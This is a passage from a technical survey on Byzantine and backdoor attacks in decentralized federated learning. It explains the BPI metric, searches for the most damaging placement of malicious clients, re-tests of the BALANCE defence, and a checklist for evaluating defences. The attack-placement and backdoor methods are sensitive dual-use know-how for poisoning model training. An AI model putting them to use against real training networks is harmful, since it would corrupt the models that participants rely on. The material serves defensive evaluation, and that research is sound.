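Byzantine Placement Influence (BPI), which Gabrielli and Tolomei introduced in September 2026, follows the malicious models further through the graph. It adds up the weights with which malicious models reach benign clients after one round, two rounds and so on, which are entries in the powers of the averaging matrix W. For a set M of malicious clients, a set H of benign ones and T rounds of training,

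$$\Phi_T(M)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{k\in M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(W^t)_{ik}$$

This is an average benign client's total exposure to malicious clients. The formula comes from a simplified attack in which every malicious client adds the same vector to its model in each round. Plain averaging carries forward the shift from earlier rounds, and each round adds a new one, so the total shift after T rounds is the sum over W, W², ..., W^T. This calculation leaves out local training.

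Take four clients in a line, 1–2–3–4, with Metropolis–Hastings weights. Every edge then has a weight of 1/3, the two end clients give themselves 2/3, and the two middle clients give themselves 1/3. If client 2 is malicious and training lasts two rounds, the exposures are:

| Benign client | From W | From W² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

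The totals add up to 4/3, which divided by the three benign clients gives a BPI of 0.44. If client 1 were malicious instead, the BPI would be 7/27, or 0.26. A single attacker therefore does better in a middle position.

With two malicious clients, the best choice is less obvious:

| Malicious pair | BPI over two rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.39 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.78 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.78 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.94 |

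Clients 1 and 3 do more damage together than clients 2 and 3, even though clients 2 and 3 hold the two best single positions. When clients 1 and 3 are malicious, all three edges lead from a malicious client to a benign one. Choosing clients 2 and 3 leaves one edge connecting two malicious clients. Ranking clients individually would therefore select the less damaging pair.

When all edges have the same weight, BPI over a single round is proportional to the fraction of malicious–benign edges. Over more rounds, BPI can differ between placements with the same fraction. For the two ring placements above, BPI over two rounds is 0.33 with even spacing and 0.29 with the malicious clients bunched together.

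#### Finding the worst placement

There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five clients out of 50, and testing each choice takes two training runs, one with the attack and one without. Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore search for a high BPI, which can be computed without training. A greedy search adds whichever client raises the score most until it has enough malicious clients. A second search then swaps a malicious client for a benign one as long as a swap raises the score. On the four-client line, the greedy search picks client 2 and then client 4, a mirror image of the best pair.

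An attacker or a tester needs only the graph, the averaging weights and the number of rounds for this search. With four malicious clients among 20, a tester can score all 4,845 placements.

#### What BPI leaves out

BPI ignores local training, so by its measure placement hardly matters in a long run. Repeated averaging spreads every client's influence evenly, so eventually each round adds the same exposure wherever the malicious clients sit. On the four-client line, the best pair's score is 2.4 times the worst pair's over two rounds, 11% higher over 30 rounds and less than 0.2% higher over 2,000.

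In practice, benign clients' training partly undoes an attack, and this keeps the damage closer to its source. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, include this effect in a model of how a backdoor spreads:

$$s(t+1)=(I-\Lambda)\,W\,s(t)+u$$

Here s lists each client's contamination, I is the identity matrix, Λ holds the share of contamination that each client's training removes per round, and u is what malicious clients inject. If training removed 10% everywhere, the best pair on the line would stay at least 29% ahead of the worst, however long training lasted. Pan and Tang describe the constant rate of removal as a first-order approximation, so such figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

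### How much placement changes the damage

Gabrielli and Tolomei tested placements with 50 clients, five of them malicious, over 30 rounds of MNIST training. The data were IID and the clients used plain averaging. They compared six families of graphs, all with an average of about four to five neighbours per client, and ran each test with five random seeds.

In the untargeted attack, every malicious client added a vector in the same random direction, 64 times as long as its own model was when it first attacked. In the backdoor attack, malicious clients put a small white square on 20% of their images, labelled those images 0, and trained normally. Each cell below gives the accuracy lost under the untargeted attack, in percentage points, followed by the backdoor's average success rate among benign clients.

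| Graph | Random | Most neighbours | Well separated | Optimized BPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of fully connected groups | 18.2 / 38.6% | 18.4 / 37.0% | 20.9 / 42.7% | 21.2 / 44.0% |
| Dragonfly (groups with more links between them) | 19.8 / 41.4% | 19.9 / 39.1% | 20.7 / 46.0% | 20.8 / 45.3% |
| Scale-free (a few hubs) | 14.1 / 19.7% | 19.6 / 49.6% | 17.1 / 34.3% | 20.5 / 59.5% |
| Communities with uneven numbers of neighbours | 16.1 / 27.2% | 20.6 / 56.0% | 16.5 / 29.7% | 21.3 / 64.7% |
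| Core and periphery | 13.1 / 17.0% | 19.3 / 50.4% | 17.1 / 31.9% | 20.8 / 60.6% |
| Random geometric (edges between nearby points) | 15.2 / 32.3% | 15.3 / 29.3% | 18.4 / 35.6% | 20.6 / 48.9% |

Optimized placement lowered accuracy by about 21 points on average, compared with 13 to 20 for random placement. The backdoor was more sensitive to placement, probably because its effect fades within a few steps of the source. In a graph with a core and a periphery, optimizing the placement raised the backdoor's success rate from 17% to 61%.

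The simple rule of choosing the clients with the most neighbours works well on graphs with hubs. It does no better than random placement on the random geometric graphs, presumably because the best-connected clients are in the same crowded area and reach the same neighbours. Placement matters least on the dragonfly graph, where the confidence intervals for random and optimized placement overlap.

A few random draws are unlikely to reveal the worst case. Gabrielli and Tolomei compared optimized placements with 5,000 random ones on each type of graph, and the optimized ones always scored at the extreme upper end. But placement matters more in their experiments because the networks are sparse and the runs are short. In the default network of Fang and colleagues, where every client has ten neighbours, the attacker can raise the malicious–benign fraction from 0.28 to at most 0.40, compared with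 from 0.10 to 0.40 on a ring.

### The re-test of BALANCE

Gabrielli and Tolomei also ran the backdoor attack on two of BALANCE's test graphs, a random graph and a ring, each with 20 clients, four of them malicious. They tested each graph with the malicious clients in their original positions and again in the positions their search found.

| Graph | Original placement | Optimized placement |
|---|---|---|
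| Random | 39.2% | 99.8% |
| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

The two columns differ only in which clients are malicious, so placement can decide whether BALANCE appears to work. The search didn't account for BALANCE's filter, so a placement designed for that filter might do even more damage.

However, the results don't show that BALANCE fails at its default settings. Gabrielli and Tolomei used γ = 1.5, κ = 0.5 and a self-weight of 0.25, whereas Fang and colleagues used 0.3, 1 and 0.5. If the same share of accepted models is malicious, those models can move a client's model 7.5 times as far in the first round under the looser settings, and about 12 times as far in the last. In the first round, a client even accepts a model that points in exactly the opposite direction to its own and is half as long. The limit on the distance between the two models later tightens to 0.91 of the length of the client's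 own model, still three times the default's starting value.

The two papers reported very different results even with the original placements, so placement can't explain the difference. Fang and colleagues reported a backdoor success rate of 1% for the worst-off client on both graphs, while Gabrielli and Tolomei found averages of 39.2% and 16.0%. The looser limit and the attack probably explain much of this gap. Fang and colleagues multiplied the malicious models by 20, which made them easy to reject. Testing BALANCE's default settings against an unscaled backdoor with an optimized placement would settle the question, but neither paper does this.

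An untargeted attack over 300 rounds followed the same pattern. It did little damage under the original placement but caused a growing loss of accuracy under the optimized one. Malicious clients shifted their models by 2.5 times the initial length. At γ = 0.3, a benign client would reject a shift that large unless its own model had grown to more than eight times the initial length, so this result also depends on the loose limit.

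In some cases the backdoor did better against BALANCE than against plain averaging. Gabrielli and Tolomei suggest that the filter can favour malicious models that stay within its limit. The low self-weight may also contribute. On a ring, plain averaging gives each neighbour a third of the weight. With a self-weight of 0.25, BALANCE gives each neighbour 0.375 if the client accepts both. If the client accepts a malicious neighbour and rejects the honest one, the malicious neighbour gets 0.75.

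### Other rules for choosing positions

BPI is the latest of several placement methods. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) proposed MaxSpAN-FL, the method used for the "well separated" column above. It assigns each client a region of nearby clients, sized so that each malicious client gets an equal share of the network. It picks the first malicious client at random, then repeatedly adds the one whose region overlaps least with those already chosen. In a second version, malicious clients may then move to a more central neighbour.

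The benefit depended on the graph. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, and IID data, benign clients on sparse geometric graphs ended with an accuracy of 20.6% under MaxSpAN-FL and 21.4% under random placement. Making the most central clients malicious was a much weaker attack, leaving benign clients at 34.3%. All the methods performed similarly on graphs with randomly drawn edges, and random placement beat every other method on one type of graph with hubs. These exceptions contradict Piaseczny and colleagues' description of their attack as consistently the most damaging. The differences between methods also shrank when the data was not IID.

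*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros et al., 2024) examines where to place malicious clients for a backdoor attack. According to Gabrielli and Tolomei, Syros and colleagues ranked clients by measures such as the number of neighbours and PageRank, a score that counts links from important clients more heavily, and found that the choice of clients substantially affects a backdoor's success. These measures score each client separately, so an attacker who uses them can pick two clients that reach the same neighbours.

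In *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel put malicious clients at the ends of long-distance shortcuts in small-world graphs and at the hubs of scale-free graphs. Both are plausibly strong positions, but neither rule applies to a ring or a regular graph, which has no hubs or shortcuts.

### When the graph changes after the attacker has chosen

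A placement can become less effective if the graph changes. Piaseczny and colleagues let the attacker choose its clients, then removed some clients and edges at random before training continued. The probability of removal ranged from 0.1 for each client and 0.02 for each edge in the mildest case to 0.3 and 0.2 in the most severe. On geometric graphs, accuracy under the hopping version of their attack rose from 21.9% in the mildest case to 27.6% in the most severe, so the attack weakened but still did more damage than the alternatives. On sparse graphs with hubs, random placement did the most damage by the end of training in all but the mildest case.

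Accidental failures therefore offer some protection against a planned placement, but a defender can't rely on them. An attacker who keeps watching the graph could wait for a better time to attack. If clients respond to changes in the graph by asking one another who is connected to whom, the attacker can give false answers.

#### False claims about the graph

False claims about the graph can't harm a client that runs BALANCE, because the only graph information it uses is its own list of neighbours. They matter when clients use reports about the graph to decide whom to learn from. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026) presents DMTT, a protocol for moving devices that use such reports.

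In DMTT, each client observes its own links directly, builds a fairly reliable picture of its neighbours' links, and treats anything further away as uncertain. Vaishnav and colleagues cite a result by Nesterenko and Tixeuil to explain why clients don't try to learn the whole graph. For every client to learn the true graph despite k malicious ones, the network must stay connected after the loss of any 2k clients. With four malicious clients, everyone would need at least nine neighbours, and a ring fails the condition with just one malicious client.

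Clients sign their claims about edges. The receiver weights each claim by its trust in the sender and reduces the weight with every step the claim has travelled. Its confidence in an edge is the weight of the claims supporting the edge divided by the total weight of all claims about it. For instance, if two clients with a trust of 0.9 confirm an edge and three with a trust of 0.1 deny it, the confidence is 1.8/2.1, or 0.86. The receiver accepts the edge only if its confidence is high enough and enough of its direct neighbours support the claim.

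Setting the required number of witnesses implicitly assumes a limit on the number of attackers. If a client requires three witnesses, three malicious neighbours that it still trusts can jointly invent an edge. A stricter mode makes the dependence on the number of attackers explicit by requiring support along k + 1 separate paths, where k is the number of malicious clients.

The receiver bases its trust on a record of confirmed and contradicted claims, and lowers that trust while the record is short. A client can make one check without knowing the graph. If a neighbour has just sent it a model, the neighbour's list of links must include that client.

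This check catches the only lie that Vaishnav and colleagues tested. Their malicious clients listed only one another, so every honest recipient noticed that it was missing from the list. After 40 to 50 rounds with 30% of clients malicious, average trust was about 0.99 in honest clients and 0.01 in malicious ones. A malicious client could pass the check by adding the recipient's name to each list and lying about everything else, in which case only the witnesses could expose it.

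The main test used 100 moving clients and two datasets from body-worn sensors, with 10% to 80% of clients malicious. The malicious clients also sent models with large Gaussian noise. DMTT gave malicious models no weight in any round, but it also compares each model's norm with that of the client's own model and tests its performance on local data. Those checks could have rejected such noisy models without the trust scores. The graph was also dense, with about 50 neighbours in each client's communication range, so positions in it mattered little.

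Vaishnav and colleagues say that DMTT always does at least as well as training alone. Their results support this on one dataset but not on the other, a set of smartphone recordings of human activities. On that dataset, with 40% to 60% of clients malicious, DMTT's accuracy was between 0.880 and 0.907, while clients that trained alone reached about 0.92. With 80% malicious, DMTT reached 0.908 and clients that trained alone reached 0.927, a difference within the variation between runs.

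BALANCE did far worse in the same test. With 70% of clients malicious, its accuracy was 0.078, below the 0.167 expected from guessing. The attack does not easily explain this. The noise has a standard deviation of 10 in each of the model's roughly 177,000 parameters, so its length is about 4,200, probably hundreds of times that of an ordinary model. With a limit anywhere near its default, BALANCE would reject the noise, and clients would at worst train alone. The cause may be the settings or the code, for example how the code handles a client that accepts none of its neighbors' models.

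#### Auditors at chosen positions

The organiser can also use knowledge of the graph. Pan and Tang have some benign clients audit their neighbours' models, and propose placing these auditors at hubs and bottlenecks so that a few can protect the network. They use different placement rules for scale-free graphs, random regular graphs and grids.

An auditor runs each received model on secret random inputs and checks for unstable or abnormal responses. It also keeps a trust score for each neighbour and gives more weight to those with higher scores. The inputs can stay secret even from an attacker who knows everything, provided that the auditor draws them after the models arrive. The attacker can still train its models to respond normally to most inputs of that kind, and it can behave well for many rounds to earn a high score.

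Auditors need to know only their own neighbours, but the organiser needs to know the whole graph to place them. An attacker who also knows the graph can work out where the auditors probably are and avoid them. On the four-client line, a perfect auditor at client 2 protects clients 3 and 4 from a malicious client 1. If client 4 is malicious instead, the auditor doesn't protect client 3. The organiser should therefore place auditors on the assumption that the attacker will choose its positions afterwards.

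#### Drawing new neighbours every round

With random peer sampling, clients draw new neighbours in each round, so no position in the graph stays valuable to an attacker, and knowing every current edge helps little. In a closed group of 20, for example, each client could pick ten neighbours from a list of the other 19 members without knowing any of the graph's edges.

The drawback of random sampling is that every benign client regularly has malicious neighbours, and sometimes all the malicious clients at once, whereas on a fixed graph a client far from the attacker may receive only weak traces of an attack. Sampling therefore spreads exposure more evenly without reducing the average, and the aggregation rule must still withstand rounds in which a client draws the most malicious neighbours.

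Clients must also make the draw themselves and use only models they have requested. If they accepted every model that arrived, four malicious clients could send models to all 16 benign ones in every round.

An open network has no membership list, so clients have to learn names from one another, and false claims become a problem again. Suppose that 20% of the names on every benign client's list are malicious. In each exchange, a client replaces its list with one from a randomly chosen contact. Benign contacts send their own lists, while malicious contacts send only the names of malicious clients. Each exchange raises the malicious share from p to 2p − p², so it goes from 20% to 36%, then 59%, then 83%. Random sampling protects clients from a planned placement only if the attacker can't influence the names they draw from.

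## Running the test and reading the results

A test of a defence has to show whether benign clients still learn from one another under attack, using only the information the threat model allows them. The defence's parameters have to be set before the attacks are run, because tuning them on attack results would give the clients information about the attacker's strategy.

### The steps in order

1. Write down the threat model, and remove from the benign clients' code every input it denies them, such as the malicious ratio.
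2. Choose the defence's parameters in runs where every client is honest, then freeze them.
3. Measure the baselines without an attack: the defence itself, plain averaging, and each client training alone.
4. Run each attack, including at least one designed for this defence.
5. Vary the share of malicious clients, the differences between clients' data, and the graph, without touching the parameters.
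6. Repeat every run with new random seeds.
7. Report the error of the worst-off benign client in each run, and how much it varies between runs.

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), which proposes a reputation-based rule, handles parameters well by fixing the settings of the rules it compares once, on a public validation benchmark, before any attack run. However, it gives Krum and the trimmed mean an upper limit on the number of malicious clients, which a test of this threat model could not do. Fang and colleagues used one pair of values for γ and κ throughout but don't explain how they chose it.

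Another useful baseline removes the four malicious clients and runs plain averaging among the other 16. This gives a fairer upper limit than an attack-free run with 20 honest clients. Under attack, four of those 20 may contribute nothing, so even a perfect filter could fall short of the attack-free result.

Testers should also pair each attacked run with a clean one. Gabrielli and Tolomei define an attack's effect as the difference between two runs with the same initial models, data split and random choices, so that chance differences in training aren't mistaken for damage. A framework such as *ByzFL* (2025) provides ready-made robust rules and simulated attacks, which can save some programming, but a DFL tester still has to apply the rule separately for every client, to that client's neighbours only.

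### Why the worst client's error matters most

Fang and colleagues' main measure is the maximum test error (Max.TER), the highest test error among the benign clients. If 15 of the 16 benign clients end at 0.10 and an attack leaves the last at 0.90, Max.TER is 0.90, but the mean is 0.15, only slightly above the 0.14 that the median rule has on MNIST without any attack. The low mean doesn't help the client with the ruined model, because DFL has no global model for it to fall back on.

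Agreement among clients is an unreliable guide to how well their models classify. Clients using the trimmed mean agreed on a useless model under attack. Neural networks with very different parameters can also classify equally well. Under the backdoor attack, self-centred clipping left benign models with a mean squared distance above 100 from their average, but their maximum error was only 0.10.

Some applications need the clients' models to agree. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of machines that sense a target together but classify it differently. For such a system, a tester should report how often the clients' models give the same answer, as well as the worst error.

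Results for a backdoor should include both the maximum attack success rate and the test error. On CelebA, where the model decides whether a face is smiling, the backdoor's success rate against plain averaging was only 0.01, but the test error was 0.48, close to random guessing.

#### How many runs are enough

Fang and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and report the average but not the spread. An average maximum error of 0.11 could come from ten runs at 0.11, or from nine at 0.10 and one at 0.20. In a side experiment where each client picked one of six robust rules at random in every round, the maximum error was 0.17 without an attack and 0.09 under Gaussian noise. Noise from malicious clients shouldn't lower the error, so this is either chance variation or a misprint, and readers can't tell which from the average alone.

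Ten runs are also too few to detect rare failures reliably. If an attack ruins some client's model in 26% of runs, there is still a 5% chance of seeing no failure in ten. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 runs without a failure. That many runs is practical for small models. For large ones, the tester should at least report the worst run alongside the average.

### Training alone as the baseline

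A defence fails if it leaves a client worse off than training alone, which gives a maximum error of 0.29 on MNIST. A defence with an error of 0.40 under attack therefore fails, even if plain averaging has an error of 0.90.

The baseline of a client training alone has to use the same data split as the test. In Fang and colleagues' test with three digits per client, a client training alone would almost never predict the seven digits it hasn't seen, so it would get about 70% of a balanced test set wrong. UBAR's error of 0.54 under Adapt in that test is poor but probably still better than training alone, whereas the same error in the default test would be a clear failure.

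Comparing the maximum error alone with the maximum error in the network can also hide a client that does worse after joining, because the two maxima may come from different clients. For example, a hospital with plenty of data might have an error of 0.05 alone and 0.11 after joining. The network's maximum of 0.11 is far below the maximum of 0.29 alone, yet this hospital should have stayed out. Subtracting each client's error in the network from its error alone and reporting the smallest gain would reveal this.

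### What BALANCE's own tests found

Fang and colleagues tested BALANCE on five datasets, with 30 clients for the smartphone activity data (HAR) and 20 for each of the other four. By default, 20% of clients were malicious. The table gives maximum errors on MNIST, and its last column shows the highest of these across all nine attacks, which include "a little is enough" and Dissensus.

| Rule | Received the malicious ratio | No attack | Adapt | Dissensus | Worst of nine attacks |
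|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | No | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Krum | Yes | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Median | No | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| FLTrust | No | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| UBAR | Yes | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| LEARN | Yes | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Self-centred clipping | No | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
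| BALANCE | No | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The last column fits the threat model best, since the attacker chooses the attack and the client doesn't know which one to expect. Krum, UBAR and FLTrust look nearly as good as BALANCE under Adapt, an attack aimed at BALANCE, but all three end at 0.90 when malicious clients train on extreme random features. Krum, the trimmed mean, UBAR and LEARN, which combines models with the trimmed mean, also had each client's true malicious ratio. Clients in this threat model don't have that information, so BALANCE's lead over these four rules is, if anything, more impressive than it looks.

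BALANCE also came first on the other datasets, but its margin and closest rival varied. This comparison covers the seven attacks from Fang and colleagues' main tests, or six for the synthetic data, where the backdoor attack doesn't apply. The last column shows the rival whose worst result was lowest.

| Dataset | BALANCE, no attack | BALANCE, worst attack | Best rival, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
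| Synthetic (mean squared error) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 3.93 (median) |
| MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.57 (LEARN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.51 (LEARN) |
| HAR | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 (Krum) |
| CelebA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.31 (median) |

HAR is the only one of the five datasets that comes already divided among real users, and it is the one where the choice of aggregation rule matters least. Krum's error on HAR was 0.10 without an attack and under every attack.

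#### More malicious clients

Fang and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 0% to 80% on MNIST. They report that only BALANCE withstood the attacks when 50% of clients were malicious, and that it withstood the Adapt attack even at 80%.

When 80% of the 20 clients are malicious, only four are benign, so each benign client has at most three benign neighbours out of ten. If positions are random, a benign client has a 9% chance of having none. A perfect filter would leave such a client training alone, with an error of about 0.29. The result at 80% therefore needs two reference lines, one for training alone and one for averaging among the four benign clients.

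A low error at 80% also wouldn't prove that BALANCE had detected the attackers. In Adapt, attackers send slightly altered copies of benign models, so a client that accepts them may receive useful information from benign clients it has no edge to.

#### Clients with three digits each

BALANCE's error in the three-digit test, 0.10 without an attack and at most 0.14 with one, is probably Fang and colleagues' most informative result. A rule that rejected every neighbour would end with an error near 0.70 in this test, so BALANCE must have accepted models from honest clients with quite different data while preventing most of the harm. The default test is less informative because a rule that rejected every neighbour would still reach an error of 0.29.

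However, this result comes from clients that had different digits but the same sort of images and the same initial model. Hospitals with different scanners would have different sorts of images, and their models might drift further apart.

#### Clients that drop out

In another test, each client had a 20% chance of disconnecting in every round. BALANCE's error stayed at or below 0.12. The error of UBAR and Krum under the Adapt attack rose from 0.14 to 0.90, and the median's error under Gaussian noise rose from 0.15 to 0.90.

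Changing neighbourhoods explain much of this. Suppose a client has six honest and four malicious neighbours, each present with probability 0.8. In 18% of rounds, at least as many malicious neighbours as honest ones are present. That is about 370 of 2,000 rounds, and the median offers no protection in those rounds. A malicious ratio computed from the full neighbour list is also often wrong for the neighbours that remain. BALANCE checks each model separately, so a neighbour's absence doesn't affect whether it accepts the other models.

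The dropouts were random, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who jams chosen links.

#### Sensitivity to the parameters

BALANCE's error rises if γ or κ is too high. A variant with a constant limit, equivalent to κ = 0, shows more precisely how much the tightening contributes. The variant's error was 0.14 instead of 0.11 under Adapt and differed by at most 0.01 under the other attacks, so the shrinking limit adds little protection on MNIST. An organiser whose clients have very different data could reasonably start with a κ well below 1, since a tight final limit can separate honest clients from one another.

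In a second variant, a client also rejected any model further away than the median distance of its neighbours' models. The error rose to 0.18 under the attack on the trimmed mean. The extra condition makes a client reject about half its neighbours even when all of them are honest.

The self-weight α matters more. When each client drew a fixed α at random between 0 and 1, BALANCE's maximum error was 0.16 without an attack and up to 0.18 with one. Plain averaging without an attack also reached 0.16, so BALANCE didn't cause the higher error without an attack. A client that draws an α near 1 trains almost alone, and its error becomes the maximum.

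#### How far these results reach

Fang and colleagues ran the adaptive attack against their own defence. This is normal for a first paper, but people who want a defence to work have little reason to keep improving an attack that has already failed. Attacks run by an independent group using the published settings would provide better evidence.

The models are also small compared with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 25 million parameters. The MNIST network has roughly 140,000 to 260,000, depending on how it handles image edges, and the HAR classifier has about 3,400. A larger model gives an attacker many more directions in which to hide a harmful change of the same length, and these tests don't measure that effect.

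An organiser who doesn't know the eventual graph can't be sure that one pair of parameters will suit it. Neighbours' models tend to differ more when few paths connect them, so a limit chosen on a dense graph may be too tight on a sparse one. The defaults worked on every graph that Fang and colleagues tried, including a ring, and in networks of 10 to 50 clients. But they kept the data and task close to the original in those tests, and later tests by other researchers suggest that the data and task matter at least as much as the graph.

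### Where other researchers agree and disagree

Li and colleagues compared BALANCE with their own system, DFL-C, in which all clients first agree on a common set of updates and then weight each update by trust. Ten clients trained a small image classifier. Under BALANCE, each client had five neighbours, at most one of them malicious. Malicious clients flipped labels. The table shows accuracies, with only one figure for DFL-C because all its clients hold the same model.

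| Data | BALANCE, no attack: mean (worst client) | BALANCE, attack: mean (worst client) | DFL-C, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 0.86 (0.81) | 0.82 (0.75) | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST, moderately uneven | 0.77 (0.66) | 0.71 (0.57) | 0.79 |
| Fashion-MNIST, very uneven | 0.63 (0.47) | 0.55 (0.35) | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.55 (0.49) | 0.51 (0.43) | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven | 0.43 (0.29) | 0.36 (0.19) | 0.46 |

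On Fashion-MNIST, label flipping lowered the worst-off client's accuracy by 6 percentage points with IID data and by 12 with very uneven data. Fang and colleagues found a drop of about one point for the same kind of attack on the same dataset.

Several differences may explain the disagreement. Fang and colleagues relabelled only one class, whereas Li and colleagues describe flipping labels to incorrect classes more generally. Training length probably also matters. Li and colleagues plot ten rounds on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 2,000 in the original test. BALANCE's limit shrinks as the fraction of training completed grows, so with κ = 1 it would fall by almost two thirds within those ten rounds, perhaps before honest models had time to approach one another. Li and colleagues don't give their values for γ and κ, so this is hard to check.

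They also omit two baselines, clients that train alone and ordinary averaging between neighbours, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from BALANCE's filter and how much from learning with five neighbours instead of the whole network. Either way, DFL-C isn't a replacement under this threat model, because it requires every pair of clients to communicate, assumes that fewer than a third are malicious, and uses the assumed number of malicious clients in its trust scores.

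The two groups agree on backdoors. Li and colleagues measured a backdoor success rate near zero against BALANCE in all rounds, and Fang and colleagues measured at most 0.02. Gabrielli and Tolomei found far higher rates, but they used a looser limit and also moved the malicious clients.

*Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) builds BALANCE into SketchGuard, which compares short summaries of models before downloading them in full. On three image datasets, SketchGuard's error stayed within 0.003 of the uncompressed filter's. The attacks included "a little is enough" and four designed for the paper to target the compression. This supports the claim that others can implement BALANCE's distance test reliably and make it more efficient. It is weaker evidence that BALANCE is robust, because two versions of a filter can perform similarly and both do badly. The paper also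 assumes that most of every client's neighbours are honest, so its results can't confirm the claim about 80%.

The most direct evidence against that claim is Vaishnav and colleagues' test, in which BALANCE did worse than guessing when 70% of clients were malicious. A below-chance result is a reason to check the implementation before judging the rule.

Commercial or academic interests bias these tests in different directions. Li and colleagues and Vaishnav and colleagues propose rivals to BALANCE, while Rangwala and colleagues build on it. A neutral comparison would use Fang and colleagues' settings and reproduce their MNIST figure of 0.10 before changing one condition at a time.

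### Evidence from real equipment

None of these tests of BALANCE took place in a deployed system. The closest to one is Li and colleagues' prototype, which ran 4 to 13 clients on separate GPU machines or Raspberry Pi computers. One training round took 3 to 10 seconds on the GPU machines and one to four hours on the Raspberry Pis. Running 2,000 rounds on the Raspberry Pis would therefore take 83 to 333 days, so a practical system would need a much shorter schedule than the one used for BALANCE's published results.

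Communication is slow too. Rangwala and colleagues consider electricity substations with connections of a few megabits per second. At 5 megabits per second, a client would need about 64 minutes per round to receive 60-million-parameter models from ten neighbours. Rangwala and colleagues cut round time to 0.61 times that of ordinary BALANCE, but they measured this on emulated links.

Real links can also alter the models. *FedSharp* tested a ring of 100 clients, 33 of them malicious, with small random errors added to every transmitted parameter. An earlier defence, Basil, in which each client picks the received model with the lowest loss, reached only 29% to 38% accuracy on MNIST. In the Gaussian attack, Basil deteriorated even though it rejected all malicious models, and it behaved much the same with no malicious clients, because noise built up as models passed from client to client. Removing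 the attackers and the noise separately distinguished the two causes, which is good practice for any test with several disturbances. FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9%, but each client must know the limit b on the number of malicious clients, because it listens to 2b predecessors and averages b models.

Such noise could also make BALANCE reject honest models. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 100,000 parameters add a vector of length about 3.2. With γ = 0.3, a client whose own parameter vector is shorter than about 10.5 would then reject an otherwise identical model in the first round. By the last round, it would accept that model only if its own vector were longer than about 29. A tester can add noise to the links in a few lines of code and count how many honest models still pass.

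Privacy measures can also change what a rule compares. Donev (2025), in *Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models*, tested networks in which each client sends a different third of its parameters to each of three neighbours. Limiting the length of updates weakened the attacks but lowered average accuracy, while a defence called Sentinel preserved accuracy but failed to stop the attacks. Donev didn't test BALANCE. If honest differences are spread evenly across the parameters, the distance over a third of them is 58% of the full distance. BALANCE's limit would then be about 1.7 times as loose if an implementation still compared that smaller distance with the length of the whole model.

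### Signs of a bad test

It helps to check what each attack does to plain averaging before looking at a defence's results, because an attack that doesn't hurt an undefended network can't show that a defence works. On MNIST, label flipping left plain averaging's error rate at 0.10 and "a little is enough" raised it only to 0.13, so BALANCE's 0.10 under both attacks is almost no evidence of robustness. Its 0.10 under Dissensus is much stronger evidence, because plain averaging reached 0.91 under that attack.

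| Sign | Check that exposes the problem |
|---|---|
| The attack barely affects plain averaging | Strengthen the attack until it does, then run it against the defence again |
| The defence's parameters come from runs under attack | Choose them again with honest clients only, freeze them and repeat the test |
| A setting depends on the malicious ratio | Make one more client malicious and see whether any benign client's settings change |
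| Only average accuracy appears | Ask for every benign client's error, or recompute it from the saved models |
| No client trains alone | Run the same data split with α = 1 |
| A low error hides a filter that rejects everyone | Count accepted models per client and round, and repeat with three classes per client |
| A backdoor test reports only accuracy on clean inputs, as in *OpenCLAW-Nexus* | Measure the attack success rate, and measure it in an unattacked model too |
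| The run stops while the curves are still moving | Double the number of rounds, since both a backdoor and link noise can grow late |
| A rival rule does worse than guessing or far worse than in its own paper | Reproduce the rival's published attack-free result first |
| All results come from one placement of malicious clients | Search for a more damaging placement and repeat the test there |
| The defence beats its rivals by 0.01 in one run | Repeat both with the same ten or more seeds and compare them seed by seed |
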